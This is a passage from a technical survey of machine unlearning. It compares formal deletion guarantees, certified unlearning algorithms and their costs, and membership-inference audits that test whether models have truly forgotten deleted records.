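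Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this by choosing deletions to expose a particular person. For one set of ten target images, removing 25 selected images per target raised the attack's success from 71% to 82%. For ten randomly chosen targets, it rose only from 67% to 71%. Carlini and colleagues chose the 25 images using their large collection of models trained on the full dataset. An ordinary attacker would have neither the dataset nor the right to delete other people's images. The effect could also occur without an attacker, since people who learn that their records are exposed may be the first to request deletion.

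This attack needs only the new model. An attacker who kept the old model can compare the two. Xue and colleagues' attack on remaining records does this, and it still performed well when the attacker deleted only 2.5% of the training data. Their attack was generally less accurate when the provider used approximate unlearning, which changed the model's outputs for remaining records more than retraining did. So an unlearning method that imitates retraining more closely can make the remaining records easier to identify.

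### A guarantee based on simulation

Cohen and colleagues propose a guarantee for people who have not requested deletion. After the first output, the provider's later outputs must reveal nothing more about the remaining records than the first output and the deleted values already do. The formal definition uses a simulator, a hypothetical algorithm that receives only the first output and the deleted values and must produce a sequence of outputs that looks like the one the provider would publish. If such a simulator exists, an attacker could run it without requesting any deletions and learn just as much about the remaining records.

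Let A(D) be the first output on a dataset D, and A(D, y₁, …, yⱼ) the output after the provider has processed deletion requests for y₁ to yⱼ. In the simplest version, A is safe for up to m deletions if there is a simulator Sim such that, for every dataset D of n records and every list of j ≤ m records in it,

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yⱼ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yⱼ)).

The symbol ≈ can mean that two distributions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, that their probabilities differ only slightly, or that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. The comparison covers the whole sequence of outputs at once, so it also limits what an attacker can learn by combining them.

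There are three versions, and each implies the one before it.

- The non-adaptive version is the one above. The attacker fixes the list of deletions in advance.
- In the static version, the attacker controls a fixed set of records, such as those from twenty accounts opened before training. They choose the next deletion after seeing each output, and may have side information about other people's records. The simulator receives the same side information.
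- In the dynamic version, the attacker starts with no records and takes over up to m of them along the way, for example by hacking accounts that look interesting in the light of earlier outputs. The simulator may also take over records and learn their contents, but it never sees an updated output.

The dynamic version also compares which records the attacker and the simulator take over. Without this comparison, a simulator could read twenty records to imitate an attacker who controls only ten, and its success would not show that the provider's outputs were harmless.

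### A noisy sum and an exact median

Suppose a provider holds numbers between 0 and 1 whose sum is 50.2, and publishes the sum plus random noise. If the noise is 0.5, the first output is 50.7. When somebody deletes 0.3, the provider subtracts it exactly and publishes 50.4. After another person deletes 0.9, it publishes 49.5. The simulator can do the same subtractions, so this algorithm satisfies all three versions perfectly. If the first output is differentially private, the remaining records keep the same protection no matter how many other records people delete. The error also stays at 0.5. To also give the deleted records differential privacy across all the outputs, the provider would need an error that grows with the number of deletions.

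Recalculating the sum and adding fresh noise after every deletion would be less safe. An attacker who deletes 99 of their own numbers one at a time can add the deleted numbers back to each later output and average all 100 outputs. This reduces the noise to a tenth and gives a much more accurate sum of everyone's numbers than the first output alone. A simulator given only the first output cannot reproduce that accuracy.

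However, exact subtraction reuses the noise in the first output, so it matches retraining only for non-adaptive requests, as the previous section explained. A provider that retrains with fresh noise avoids this limitation but exposes the remaining records a little more with each output.

The exact median fails the new guarantee. In the opening example, suppose w is either 1/4 or 3/4. In both cases, the simulator receives a first output of 1 and a deleted value of 1, so its output distribution must be the same. To satisfy (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, it would have to produce 1/4 with probability at least 1 − δ when w is 1/4, and 3/4 with probability at least 1 − δ when w is 3/4. Since both probabilities come from the same distribution, they add up to at most 1, so δ must be at least 1/2 for any ε.

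Cohen and colleagues allow for such tasks by giving the simulator additional information g(D) about the dataset. If g is empty, the guarantee is unchanged. If g(D) is the whole dataset, every algorithm passes, so the guarantee is worthless. In the median example, g would have to reveal w, which makes Bob's loss of privacy explicit. They suggest that the extra leakage may be acceptable if g is itself differentially private. A provider can also replace the exact median with an approximation that is easier to simulate, but the guarantee doesn't cover anything its first output reveals.

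This exclusion matters because a provider that publishes its whole dataset at the start satisfies the guarantee. A provider that publishes a model and then ignores every deletion request also satisfies it, since the simulator only has to repeat the first output. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker knows the deleted values, so it does not hide them. A provider still needs separate guarantees that deletion takes place and that the first output is private.

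### Why each output can look safe on its own

Some definitions examine each output separately. Cohen and colleagues use a random mask to show the weakness of this approach. Suppose each record is a string of d bits, and the provider's first output is a random string z, independent of the data. When someone deletes a record, the provider picks a random remaining record y and publishes z ⊕ y, a string with a 1 wherever the bits of z and y differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

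For example, if z is 1011 and y is 0110, the second output is 1101. Each output on its own is equally likely to be any string of four bits, whatever the data. But an attacker with both can calculate 1011 ⊕ 1101 = 0110, which is the complete record of someone who never asked for deletion. If the provider used the deleted record in place of y, the same calculation would reveal that record.

Cohen and colleagues use this example to criticize definitions such as Chourasia and Shah's in *Forget Unlearning*, which compares each model separately with one that never depended on the deleted record. Forbidding secret state doesn't prevent the problem, because the deletion algorithm can read z from its last published output. The provider could prevent it by making each update differentially private for the remaining records even when the attacker knows the previous output. The simulation guarantee also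 rules it out, because the simulator is given z and the deleted record but not y.

### Comparing the definitions

Most standards proposed as alternatives to retraining protect the person who requests deletion. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan proposed one of the strictest in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). Suppose a user, Alice, deletes her data. Under their definition, which Cohen and colleagues call deletion-as-compliance, everything other people see, together with the provider's state after the deletion, must look as though she had never contributed. Since she might request deletion at any time, nobody may learn anything about her data beforehand either. This suits private file storage but rules out a public message board, where other users are meant to read what Alice writes.

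Gao and colleagues weakened this definition. If Alice contributes two records and deletes one, other people may notice that she deleted something, but they must not be able to tell which record. The attacker sees only the models' outputs, not the provider's state. An exact sum still fails this weaker definition, because the amount by which it falls reveals which record Alice deleted.

Deletion-as-control, defined in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, does not require secrecy. The provider may use Alice's data freely until she requests deletion. After that, the provider's state must have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve her, given the messages that everyone else actually sent. If Bob copied Alice's post on a message board, the provider must delete her post but may keep Bob's copy.

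Formally, let R be the provider's random bits, and suppose someone replays the other people's messages to the provider without Alice, using different random bits R′. It must be possible to choose R′ so that it is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from R and the replay ends in the same state as the original run with probability at least 1 − δ. Perfect retraining meets this definition because, once Alice's record is gone, the provider holds only what others sent. The exact median therefore meets it too, even though it exposes Bob, because his number is in the dataset with or without Alice.

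Chourasia and Shah's definition also concerns the deleted record, but it covers requests that depend on earlier outputs. A message board does not satisfy it. Suppose someone reads Alice's post and then asks the provider to delete it, along with Bob's post if Alice mentioned him or Charlie's if she did not. A later visitor who knows this plan can tell whether Alice mentioned Bob by seeing whether Bob's or Charlie's post is missing. The simulated output in the definition may depend on every record except the deleted one, so the definition protects the people whose records remain only indirectly, through the need for privacy described in the previous section.

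The table compares these four definitions with the simulation guarantee.

| Definition | Whom it protects | What the attacker sees | Does perfect retraining pass? | Does it allow exact sums? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion-as-compliance (Garg and colleagues) | The person who deletes, before and after the request | Everything other people see, and the provider's state after the deletion | No | No |
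| Gao and colleagues | The person who deletes, by hiding which record it was | Model outputs before and after the deletion | No | No |
| Deletion-as-control | The person who deletes, against later use by the provider | The provider's state after the deletion, and what others sent | Yes | Yes |
| Chourasia and Shah | The person who deletes | Models published after the deletion | Only for non-adaptive requests | Only for non-adaptive requests |
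| Simulation guarantee (Cohen and colleagues) | People who have not deleted anything | Every output and the deleted values | For some tasks, such as exact sums, but not for medians | Yes |

A provider can combine deletion-as-control, which limits what it keeps about people who leave, with the simulation guarantee, which limits what their departure reveals about everyone else. An exact sum satisfies both guarantees, but neither hides the deleted number.

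## Algorithms that meet the stricter guarantees and what they cost

A provider can erase a deleted record by continuing to train on the remaining data and adding random noise at every step. Chourasia and Shah propose this method in *Forget Unlearning* to satisfy their own definition of deletion. The provider trains the first model from random parameters, using the update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2η) · σZ.

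L is the average loss on the current records plus the regularisation term (λ/2)‖θ‖², η is the step size, σ sets the amount of noise, and Z is a fresh vector of standard normal random numbers. When a request arrives, the provider replaces the record in the database and runs a fixed number of further steps from the last published model, so the method needs no secret state.

### How the same noise protects and erases

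Suppose a model has one parameter, which estimates the average of the records, and each step moves it halfway to the average and then adds noise. After many steps, the parameter follows a normal distribution centred on the average. Its variance v stays constant because the noise added at each step replaces the variance lost by moving towards the average.

If two normal distributions have the same variance v and centres a distance g apart, the Rényi divergence of order q between them is qg²/(2v). Changing Bob's record, which stays in the database, would shift the average by a small distance g. The noise protects him if v is large enough to keep the divergence below a limit ε_dp.

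When the provider deletes Alice's record, the average shifts, but the model is still centred on the old average. Its divergence from a model that never used her record is therefore at most ε_dp at first. Each further step halves the distance between the centres, which divides the divergence by four, so four steps are enough to reduce it from 1 to below 0.01. Bob's protection stays at ε_dp because every step uses his record again.

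### Counting the steps for convex losses

Chourasia and Shah prove a similar result for convex losses in general. They assume that the gradient of the loss on a single record is never longer than G, and that it changes by at most βs when the parameters move a distance s. The smaller β is, the smoother the loss. The condition number κ = (λ + β)/λ compares the greatest possible curvature of L with the least. For n records, d parameters and r deletions at once, the provider sets σ² = 4qG²/(λε_dp n²) and needs

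deletion steps ≥ 4κ log(ε_dp/ε_dd),

deletion steps ≥ 4κ log max{5κ, 8ε_dp r²/(qd)}, and

training steps ≥ 4κ log(ε_dp n²/(4qd)).

The first condition erases the deleted record to within ε_dd. The other two keep the training loss close to the best that any differentially private algorithm can achieve.

Suppose β = 1, λ = 0.1, ε_dp = 1, ε_dd = 0.01, n = 100,000, q = 10, d = 100 and r = 1. Then κ is 11. Erasing the record takes 44 log 100 steps, or 203 after rounding up, and restoring accuracy takes 44 log 55, or 177. A deletion needs the larger of the two, 203 steps. Training takes 44 log 2,500,000, or 649, so a deletion takes less than a third as many steps as retraining, although every step still goes through all 100,000 records. If G is 1, σ is only 0.0002.

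Deleting up to 111 records at once takes the same 203 steps, and deleting 1,000 takes 396. The guarantee covers each deleted record separately. If requests are non-adaptive, an attacker's true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 14 percentage points.

With adaptive requests, ε_dp = 1 is too weak, because every published model that requesters have seen adds ε_dp to the total. The previous example of five models and a total of 0.1 required an ε_dp of 0.018. Using that value here makes σ about 7.5 times as large, with 472 steps for training and 177 for deletion. Ignoring constants, the bound on the extra training loss rises from 0.0000001 to 0.0000056. The bound is still low under strict privacy for a small model with many records, but with only 1,000 records it would be 0.056. The adaptive theorem also has the gap described earlier.

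An attacker who kept the old model learns more about Alice. If requests are non-adaptive, the two models together reveal no more about her than the old one did, but that amount is limited by ε_dp, not ε_dd. The 203 steps add no protection against this attacker.

### Why non-convex losses are harder

Neural networks have non-convex losses, which can have several separate valleys. In the one-parameter example, every run moves toward the same average. With two valleys, a run may stay for a long time in the one where it started, so its position still reveals its starting point. The starting point stops mattering only after the noise has moved the run across the ridge between the valleys.

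Chourasia and Shah also have a theorem for this case, but it requires very small steps. With the values above, and a loss that never exceeds a quarter of σ², the theorem requires about 79 billion steps to train a model with 100 parameters and 34 billion to delete one record.

*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses nearly the same algorithm and compares its result with retraining. If a noisy step takes the parameters outside a ball of radius R, the provider moves them back into it. The distribution of the parameters then converges to a single limit during training, even when the loss is non-convex, and each deletion step brings it closer to the limit for the dataset without the deleted data.

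However, the guaranteed progress can be tiny. If R is 1 and each step adds noise of variance 0.01 to every parameter, the bound contains a factor of e^400, and the guaranteed reduction in divergence per step is less than one part in 10^170. Chien and colleagues call their non-convex bound too loose for practical use, and they tested only logistic regression, which is convex.

In those tests, deleting one record took a single step and gave accuracy similar to retraining for 10,000 steps. Deleting 100 records at once with ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps. The test setup favours unlearning, because retraining always ran for 10,000 steps and started from random parameters with a mean of 1,000, which is probably far from the solution.

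### Erasing the starting point of a neural network

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid assumptions about the loss by limiting the length of the parameter vector. In their model-clipping method, the provider takes the trained model and repeats the update

θ ← clip(θ − η(g + λθ)) + σZ,

where g is the gradient on a random batch of retained records. The clipping step shrinks any vector longer than C to length C. The original training can use any algorithm. After the noisy steps, the provider trains normally on the retained records to recover accuracy, then publishes the result.

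Any two clipped models are at most 2C apart, so the noise makes them partly indistinguishable regardless of their origin. For a fixed ε, each step multiplies δ by a factor below 1. With ε = 1 and σ = C, the factor is 0.51, so 18 steps reduce δ from 1 to below 0.00001. With σ = C/2, the factor is 0.93 and the provider needs 152 steps. A single step would require a σ of about 7.5C to achieve the same reduction.

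A second version clips the model only once, at the start, and then clips the gradients. The next table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10 after deleting a random 10% of the images. The network had only 20,000 parameters, and the certificate used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
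|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 | 24 |

Both methods saved the least at the highest accuracy target, and even 50% is poor for this dataset. Koloskova and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images, training and unlearning only three new layers on top. Gradient clipping reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining those layers. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100 within 50 passes, even at ε = 50.

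Dolgova and Stich (2026) explain in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* why larger savings are difficult. The certificate holds for any two starting models, so it also covers a model with random parameters. Suppose unlearning from the trained model, including the recovery phase, fails to reach a target accuracy 5% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the same procedure started from random parameters fails at most 13.6% of the time. Starting from random parameters is a form of retraining, so if unlearning reaches good accuracy quickly and reliably, retraining can do so almost as well.

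This argument applies to methods whose number of steps doesn't depend on the starting model, and it assumes that a slightly less reliable retraining run takes about as long as the original. The argument casts doubt on Koloskova and colleagues' explanation that their method is faster because it preserves useful information from the old model. Part of the speedup may arise because the noise and clipping produce a better starting point than ordinary random parameters. Running the same procedure on an untrained model would show how large that part is.

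Another problem is that the total noise grows with the number of parameters. If each of d parameters receives noise with standard deviation σ, the noise vector has length of about σ√d. That is about 141σ for 20,000 parameters and 2,090σ for 4.36 million, the size of one of Dolgova and Stich's networks. When they applied noisy fine-tuning to a small image transformer, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover in 300 further steps.

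Their remedy is to divide the parameter space into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so that training can partly repair each disturbance before the next. They also replace the worst-case clipping distance with an estimate of the actual distance between the trained model and a retrained one. After deleting one CIFAR-10 class, their method took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.4% accuracy on new images, compared with 46.4 minutes and 86.1% for retraining. The accuracy gap is uncertain because ordinary fine-tuning scored 95.6% in the same comparison, which suggests that some figures include the deleted class and others don't.

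Estimating the distance also weakens the certificate. Dolgova and Stich estimate it from ten pairs of training runs, each with one run on the full data and one with records removed. Even if no pair exceeds the estimate, the true violation rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, far above the δ of 0.00001. The calibration is also slow. If each of the 20 runs took as long as retraining, the provider would have to process about 21 deletions before saving any time, and a different pattern of deletions would require a new calibration.

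### Rewinding part of the training

A provider can also return to an earlier point in training and repeat only the remaining steps. In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan (2024) prove a certificate for this approach. The provider trains by ordinary gradient descent for T steps, saves the parameters K steps before the end, and publishes the final parameters with noise. To delete m of the n records, the provider loads the saved parameters, runs K steps on the retained records, adds fresh noise and publishes the result.

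The saved parameters still depend on the deleted records, which influenced the first T − K steps. The noise has to hide that influence, so its standard deviation must be

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (βnε), where

h(K) = [(1 + ηβn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηβ)^K.

G and β again bound the size of the gradient and how fast the gradient changes. The formula allows for the worst case, in which two training runs move further apart at every step.

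The next table applies it with n = 100,000, m = 1,000, G = β = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Share of training repeated | σ after 100 training steps | σ after 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 2,244 |
| Half | 0.104 | 2,121 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 1,300 |

Repeating half the steps reduces the noise by 38% for the short training run but by only 5% for the long one, where the remaining noise would make any model useless. The certificate is therefore most useful when training is short or the steps are small.

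Mu and Klabjan tested the method on hospital records and photographs of faces, each time deleting all data from 1% to 2% of the people. They measured how often a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the tests below, they fixed σ at 0.01 instead of deriving it from a chosen ε.

On the hospital data, repeating about a tenth of the training gave about the same score on new records as retraining (0.733 and 0.732). On the faces, it gave a lower score than retraining without noise (0.948 and 0.984), and repeating 74% of the training raised the score to 0.953.

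These experiments don't fully match the theorem. Mu and Klabjan estimated G and β by sampling, which can miss the worst case. They also trained on large batches, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues point out that the proof covers only full-batch training. Their audit did not refute the certificates of rewind-to-delete or model clipping.

### Unlearning without the original data

All these methods need the remaining records, which a provider may have discarded or never held. Basaran and colleagues replace them with surrogate data from a similar population. Their method takes a single Newton step, like Guo and colleagues' certified removal, but estimates the curvature of the loss from the surrogate data and the deleted records, which the provider must still have. The provider then adds noise to the new parameters.

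The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. The noise depends on the total variation distance between the original and surrogate populations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. Suppose there are 100,000 original records, 100,000 surrogate records and 100 deletions, the minimum curvature is 0.1, and the other constants and the gradient of the deleted records all equal 1. If the populations are identical, the updated parameters are at most 0.002 from the retrained ones. At a total variation distance of 0.1, this limit rises to 0.022, so the provider needs 11 times as much noise.

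The provider can't measure this distance without the original data. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the trained model and the surrogate data, and acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee. If the provider estimated 0.1 when the true distance was 0.2, the noise would be about half what the theorem requires.

However, this method has an advantage for people whose records remain. It calculates the new model from the old model, the deleted records and the surrogate data, so anyone who has these can do the same calculation. The method therefore appears to satisfy Cohen and colleagues' simulation guarantee, as long as the surrogate data and the noise setting reveal nothing about the remaining people. The other methods in this section train again on the remaining records after each deletion, and none has a known proof of that guarantee.

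### Requests, releases and attackers that the proofs cover

The next table compares the proofs for adaptive requests, a series of published models, and attackers who kept the model from before the deletion.

| Method | Adaptive requests | Repeated releases | Attacker with the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient descent, *Forget Unlearning* | Proof with a gap; each model seen adds ε_dp | Covered for deleted records | Only the original model's ε_dp |
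| Langevin unlearning, Chien and colleagues | No proof found | Proved for each model in a non-adaptive sequence | Only the privacy of the original training |
| Noisy fine-tuning, Koloskova and colleagues | No proof found | Non-adaptive sequences only | No protection |
| Block-wise fine-tuning, Dolgova and Stich | No proof found | No proof found | No protection |
| Rewind-to-delete, Mu and Klabjan | No proof found | Weaker as total deletions grow | No proof found |
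| Surrogate data, Basaran and colleagues | No proof found | No proof found | No protection |

Chien and colleagues expect their method to handle adaptive requests because it keeps no secret state, but they leave the proof to future work. Model clipping may also stay close to its reference model under adaptive requests, since its certificate holds for every starting model and the method uses fresh noise each time. But this wouldn't satisfy Chourasia and Shah's definition, because the normal training at the end gives the remaining records no differential privacy, so those records could still encode information about someone whose record was deleted.

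Rewind-to-delete has a weakness when the provider publishes many models. The saved parameters are secret state that still reflects the deleted records. If the provider returns to the same parameters for every request, an attacker who knows the remaining records could combine the published models and average out much of the noise. The certificate for each model doesn't limit what the attacker can learn by combining them.

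The noise in rewind-to-delete also gives only partial protection against someone who has the model from before the deletion. In the face experiment, the U-Leak attack, which compares that model with the one produced after the deletion, ranked a deleted record above an unused one 77% of the time when the provider repeated about a tenth of the training. The figure was 81% after full retraining without noise, and guessing would give 50%.

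### Large language models

Certified unlearning remains out of reach for most large language models. In 2026, Dolgova and Stich still described its scalability to very large models as limited. The formulas in this section suggest that this is because the noise vector gets longer as the number of parameters grows. It would be about 84,000σ long for a language model with seven billion parameters, compared with 141σ for Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Adding the noise in blocks spreads the disturbance over time, but every parameter still receives noise.

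Other proofs depend on quantities that nobody can calculate for a language model. Rewind-to-delete needs an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes, and the noise it adds grows exponentially with that bound and with the length of training. Its proof also assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, but developers train language models on small batches. Dolgova and Stich's method requires repeated training runs to estimate the distance its proof depends on, although the purpose of unlearning is to avoid even one such run.

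Koloskova and colleagues' theorem formally applies to a language model, because it makes no assumptions about the loss or the original training. But the provider would still have to restore the model's performance after adding noise, and a certificate that covers every starting model leaves little room to do this faster than retraining.

A provider can avoid much of the difficulty by freezing the parameters of a language model that somebody else trained on public text and training a small additional component on private records. Koloskova and colleagues used this arrangement with ResNet-18. Noise in the small component is easier to repair, and the certificate covers the private records but not anyone's data in the public text.

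## Testing whether a model has been unlearned

Most unlearning methods for large neural networks come without a proof, so researchers test them by attacking the resulting models. Such a test can refute a claimed ε but cannot establish one. Suppose a provider claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ. An auditor trains 1,000 models on a certain record and then has each one unlearn it, and trains another 1,000 models that never use the record. An attack labels 400 models in the first group and 50 in the second as "deleted". The auditor can be 95% confident that the true-positive rate is at least 37% and the false-positive rate is at most 6.5%. The ratio of the two rates is then at least about 5.7, but ε = 1 permits a ratio of at most e, or about 2.7, so the claim is false. The results imply that ε is at least log 5.7, or about 1.7.

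With the same rates but only 100 models in each group, this lower bound would be 0.99, too low to refute the claim. The test might also fail to refute the claim if the auditor chose a weaker attack or a record that the model barely memorised. A low bound can therefore mean either that the unlearning worked or that the test was weak.

### Why average scores mislead

Many evaluations report an attack's average accuracy over randomly chosen deleted records. Suppose 1,000 people have their records deleted, and an attack identifies ten of them with certainty but can only guess about the rest. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, which looks like a successful deletion, although ten people have no protection.

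An attack that applies one rule to every record can also miss leaks that a more careful attack would find. Suppose a model gives an ordinary cat photograph the correct label with 97% confidence if it never saw the photograph, and 99% if it saw and then unlearned it. For an unusual photograph, the figures are 10% and 40%. A separate threshold for each photograph distinguishes deleted from unused, but no single threshold works for both, because the ordinary photograph scores higher when unused than the unusual one does when deleted. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* introduced a per-record attack called U-LiRA. The attacker trains some stand-in models that unlearned the record and others that never used it, then checks which group the real model's confidence fits better. According to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues,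 2025), U-LiRA showed that existing unlearning methods were more vulnerable than earlier attacks had suggested.

Naderloui and colleagues argue that U-LiRA still underestimates the leak because its tests use random records. Their attack, RULI, targets records that models are especially likely to memorise. The attacker can query only the final model but knows the training and unlearning algorithms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, RULI identified at least 20% of the targeted images that a gradient-ascent method had unlearned from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. It identified up to 54% of the targeted seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text. Ignoring δ and sampling error, the first result is incompatible with any certified ε below 3.0, and the second with any below 4.0.

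RULI's second attack tries to tell whether an output on a deleted record comes from an unlearned model or a retrained one. Naderloui and colleagues use it because two models can have the same overall accuracy but give different outputs on individual records. Normally only the provider can run this test, since it requires retrained models for comparison.

Per-record tests take a lot of computation. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) reports that a standard per-record attack needs 512 stand-in models and 4.8 GPU hours for each record. The paper's faster version trains only two stand-ins, one with the record and one without, and queries them on flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the image. This cut the time by 88.3%. However, the variation in one model's outputs across copies of an image is not the same as the variation across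 training runs, so the attack may misjudge how unusual an output is.

Gu and colleagues apply their attack to differentially private models and test the remaining records as well as the deleted ones. They require log(true-positive rate / false-positive rate) to stay below the original ε for every remaining record, and below a much smaller number, such as 0.01, for every deleted one. They find that approximate unlearning makes some remaining records and some deleted records easier to identify. The limit for deleted records is almost impossible to check by experiment. If an attack labels about half the models in each group "deleted", an auditor needs about 77,000 models per group to measure the logarithm to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

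### A game in which retraining scores zero

An attack can seem to succeed by chance, even against a retrained model. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, give an example with six records, A to F. An attack on a retrained model labels A, E and F as deleted whichever records the provider deleted, because a retrained model doesn't depend on the deleted records. The attack's accuracy therefore depends on how the records were divided. It is right about four of the six records if the forget set is D, E and F, but only two if the forget set is A, B and C.

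Tu and colleagues remove this effect with a game. They divide the data at random into a retain set, a forget set and an equally large test set that the model never uses. The provider trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the unlearned model and records from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set the records came from. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "deleted" for deleted records and for unused ones, averaged over every possible division of the data. This advantage is always zero when the provider retrains the model from scratch on the retain set alone.

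Averaging over every division would take far too long, so the practical version uses two that are identical except that the forget set and the test set are swapped. In the example, the attack labels two of the three records D, E and F as "deleted", and one of A, B and C. The difference is +1/3 in one division and −1/3 in the other, so the average is zero. If an imperfect method raised the attack's scores for deleted records enough to change one label across the two divisions, the advantage would be 1/6.

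Certified removal limits the advantage in the full game to

2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

The proof replaces the unlearned model with a retrained one, for which the advantage is zero. The certificate limits how much this replacement can change the rate of "deleted" answers. The limit applies once to deleted records and once to unused ones, which gives the factor of 2. With δ = 0, the advantage is at most 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.92 at ε = 1. The bound reaches 1, the largest possible advantage, at ε = log 3 (about 1.1), so the theorem gives no useful limit for larger ε.

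Tu and colleagues used four existing attacks to test seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attacks' measured advantage was 0.007 against retraining and only 0.413 against a model that had unlearned nothing, so they miss a lot. Two methods that changed only the network's last layer scored slightly worse than doing nothing. The best approximate method, SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set, reduced the advantage to 0.112.

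But another table in the same paper casts doubt on SSD's result. In that table, an attack ranks a random deleted record above a random unused one with probability 0.756 for SSD and 0.512 for retraining. An attack that scores 0.756 must have an advantage of at least 0.30 at some threshold. If both tables describe the same models, SSD's low score comes from a poor choice of threshold rather than good unlearning. This can happen because the game doesn't guarantee a strong attacker, even though it guarantees that retraining scores zero.

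### An audit that guesses many deletions at once

A test that gets one yes-or-no answer from each model needs a great many models to prove that ε is large. Sarmasarkar and colleagues calculate that an attack with no errors in 200,000 trials would show only that ε is at least about 10.2. Their audit, published in July 2026, gets more information from each model because the attack must identify which of many batches of records the provider deleted.

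1. The auditor sets aside a pool of candidate batches and randomly selects half of them.
2. They train a model on the retain set plus the selected batches, then unlearn those batches.
3. They look at the unlearned model and guess which batches they had selected. They may abstain on uncertain ones, but must guess "selected" and "not selected" equally often.
4. They repeat this with new selections, count the correct guesses in each run and calculate the smallest ε that could plausibly explain the average.

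The auditor makes the guess without using the selection or the noise in training and unlearning, but can use both algorithms, the model's initial parameters and the order in which training visits the records. To learn what to expect, the auditor first performs many calibration runs with known selections.

The certificate compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but the audit compares unlearned models with each other. Suppose there are six candidate batches, A to F. Whichever three the auditor selects and deletes, the same retain set is left, so every unlearned model must resemble the same retrained model. With δ = 0, any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely after deleting A, B and C as after retraining, and at most e^ε times as likely after retraining as after deleting D, E and F. It is therefore at most e^(2ε) times as likely after deleting A, B and C as after deleting D, E and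 F. The audit thus gives a lower bound on 2ε, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues divide by two to get a bound on ε.

There are 20 ways to select three batches out of six, so a random guess names the right three 5% of the time. If ε is 1, their formula limits any attacker's success rate to e²/(e² + 19), or 28%. An auditor who succeeds clearly more often than that has shown that ε is greater than 1.

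### Results on images and Shakespeare

The next table gives lower bounds on ε for four heuristic methods. The CIFAR-100 classifier reached about 55% accuracy on new images, and its forget pool held 4,500 images. In the first column, the auditor chose the pool at random, while in the second it came from largely different classes than the retain set. The text model predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and its pool contained the lines of 33 roles.

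| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating ascent and ordinary training | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| One Newton step plus noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

Most of the CIFAR-100 bounds are above 50, while the Shakespeare bounds are all 17 or lower. After gradient ascent, the image classifier correctly classified 59% of the deleted images and 54% of new ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the deletion had nearly worked.

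By the paper's formula, a bound of 80 corresponds to an attacker being right on roughly two thirds of 3,000 guesses. For a single image, that accuracy would require an ε of only about 0.7. The bound is so much larger because the certificate covers the whole forget set at once, and random guessing would almost never be right two thirds of the time over 3,000 images. So the methods clearly fail as certified unlearning for large forget sets, but the typical deleted image is much less exposed than a value of 80 suggests.

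The Newton method has a certificate for convex losses, but the image classifier's loss isn't convex. The method also adds noise. Increasing that noise tenfold reduced the bound from 142.5 to 0.2, but the classifier's accuracy on new images fell from 51% to 19%.

For model clipping, a certified method, the bound was about zero in every setting, even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000. Bounds for rewind-to-delete were also small. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe this as a sharp separation between certified and heuristic methods, but they tested the heuristic methods with 4,500 batches of one image each and the certified ones with six batches of 750. Even an auditor who guessed all six batches correctly in all 100 runs would get a bound of only about 3.2, so the six-batch audit could not have refuted a claim of ε = 10.

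Batch size also mattered for gradient ascent, where the highest bound fell from 90 with single images to 13 with batches of 100 and 1.3 with batches of 500. A heuristic method can therefore look nearly as good as a certified one when tested with large batches. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large batches for the certified methods because the noise hides small ones too well for the attack to work. That is a sensible way to look for a violation, but the results don't measure how much better the certified methods are.

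The rewind-to-delete test is also weak because the audited model had learned little that could be unlearned. The audit used full-batch training, as the theorem requires, and the resulting classifier reached only about 4% accuracy on 100 classes.

The audit gave more informative results for simple models. In one test, the provider added noise directly to the parameters of a linear regression. The audit found a lower bound of 0.39 when the certified ε was 1, and 2.5 when it was 10. These tests used Sekhari and colleagues' definition, which compares the two models directly, so the bound does not have to be divided by two.

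### The restriction to δ = 0

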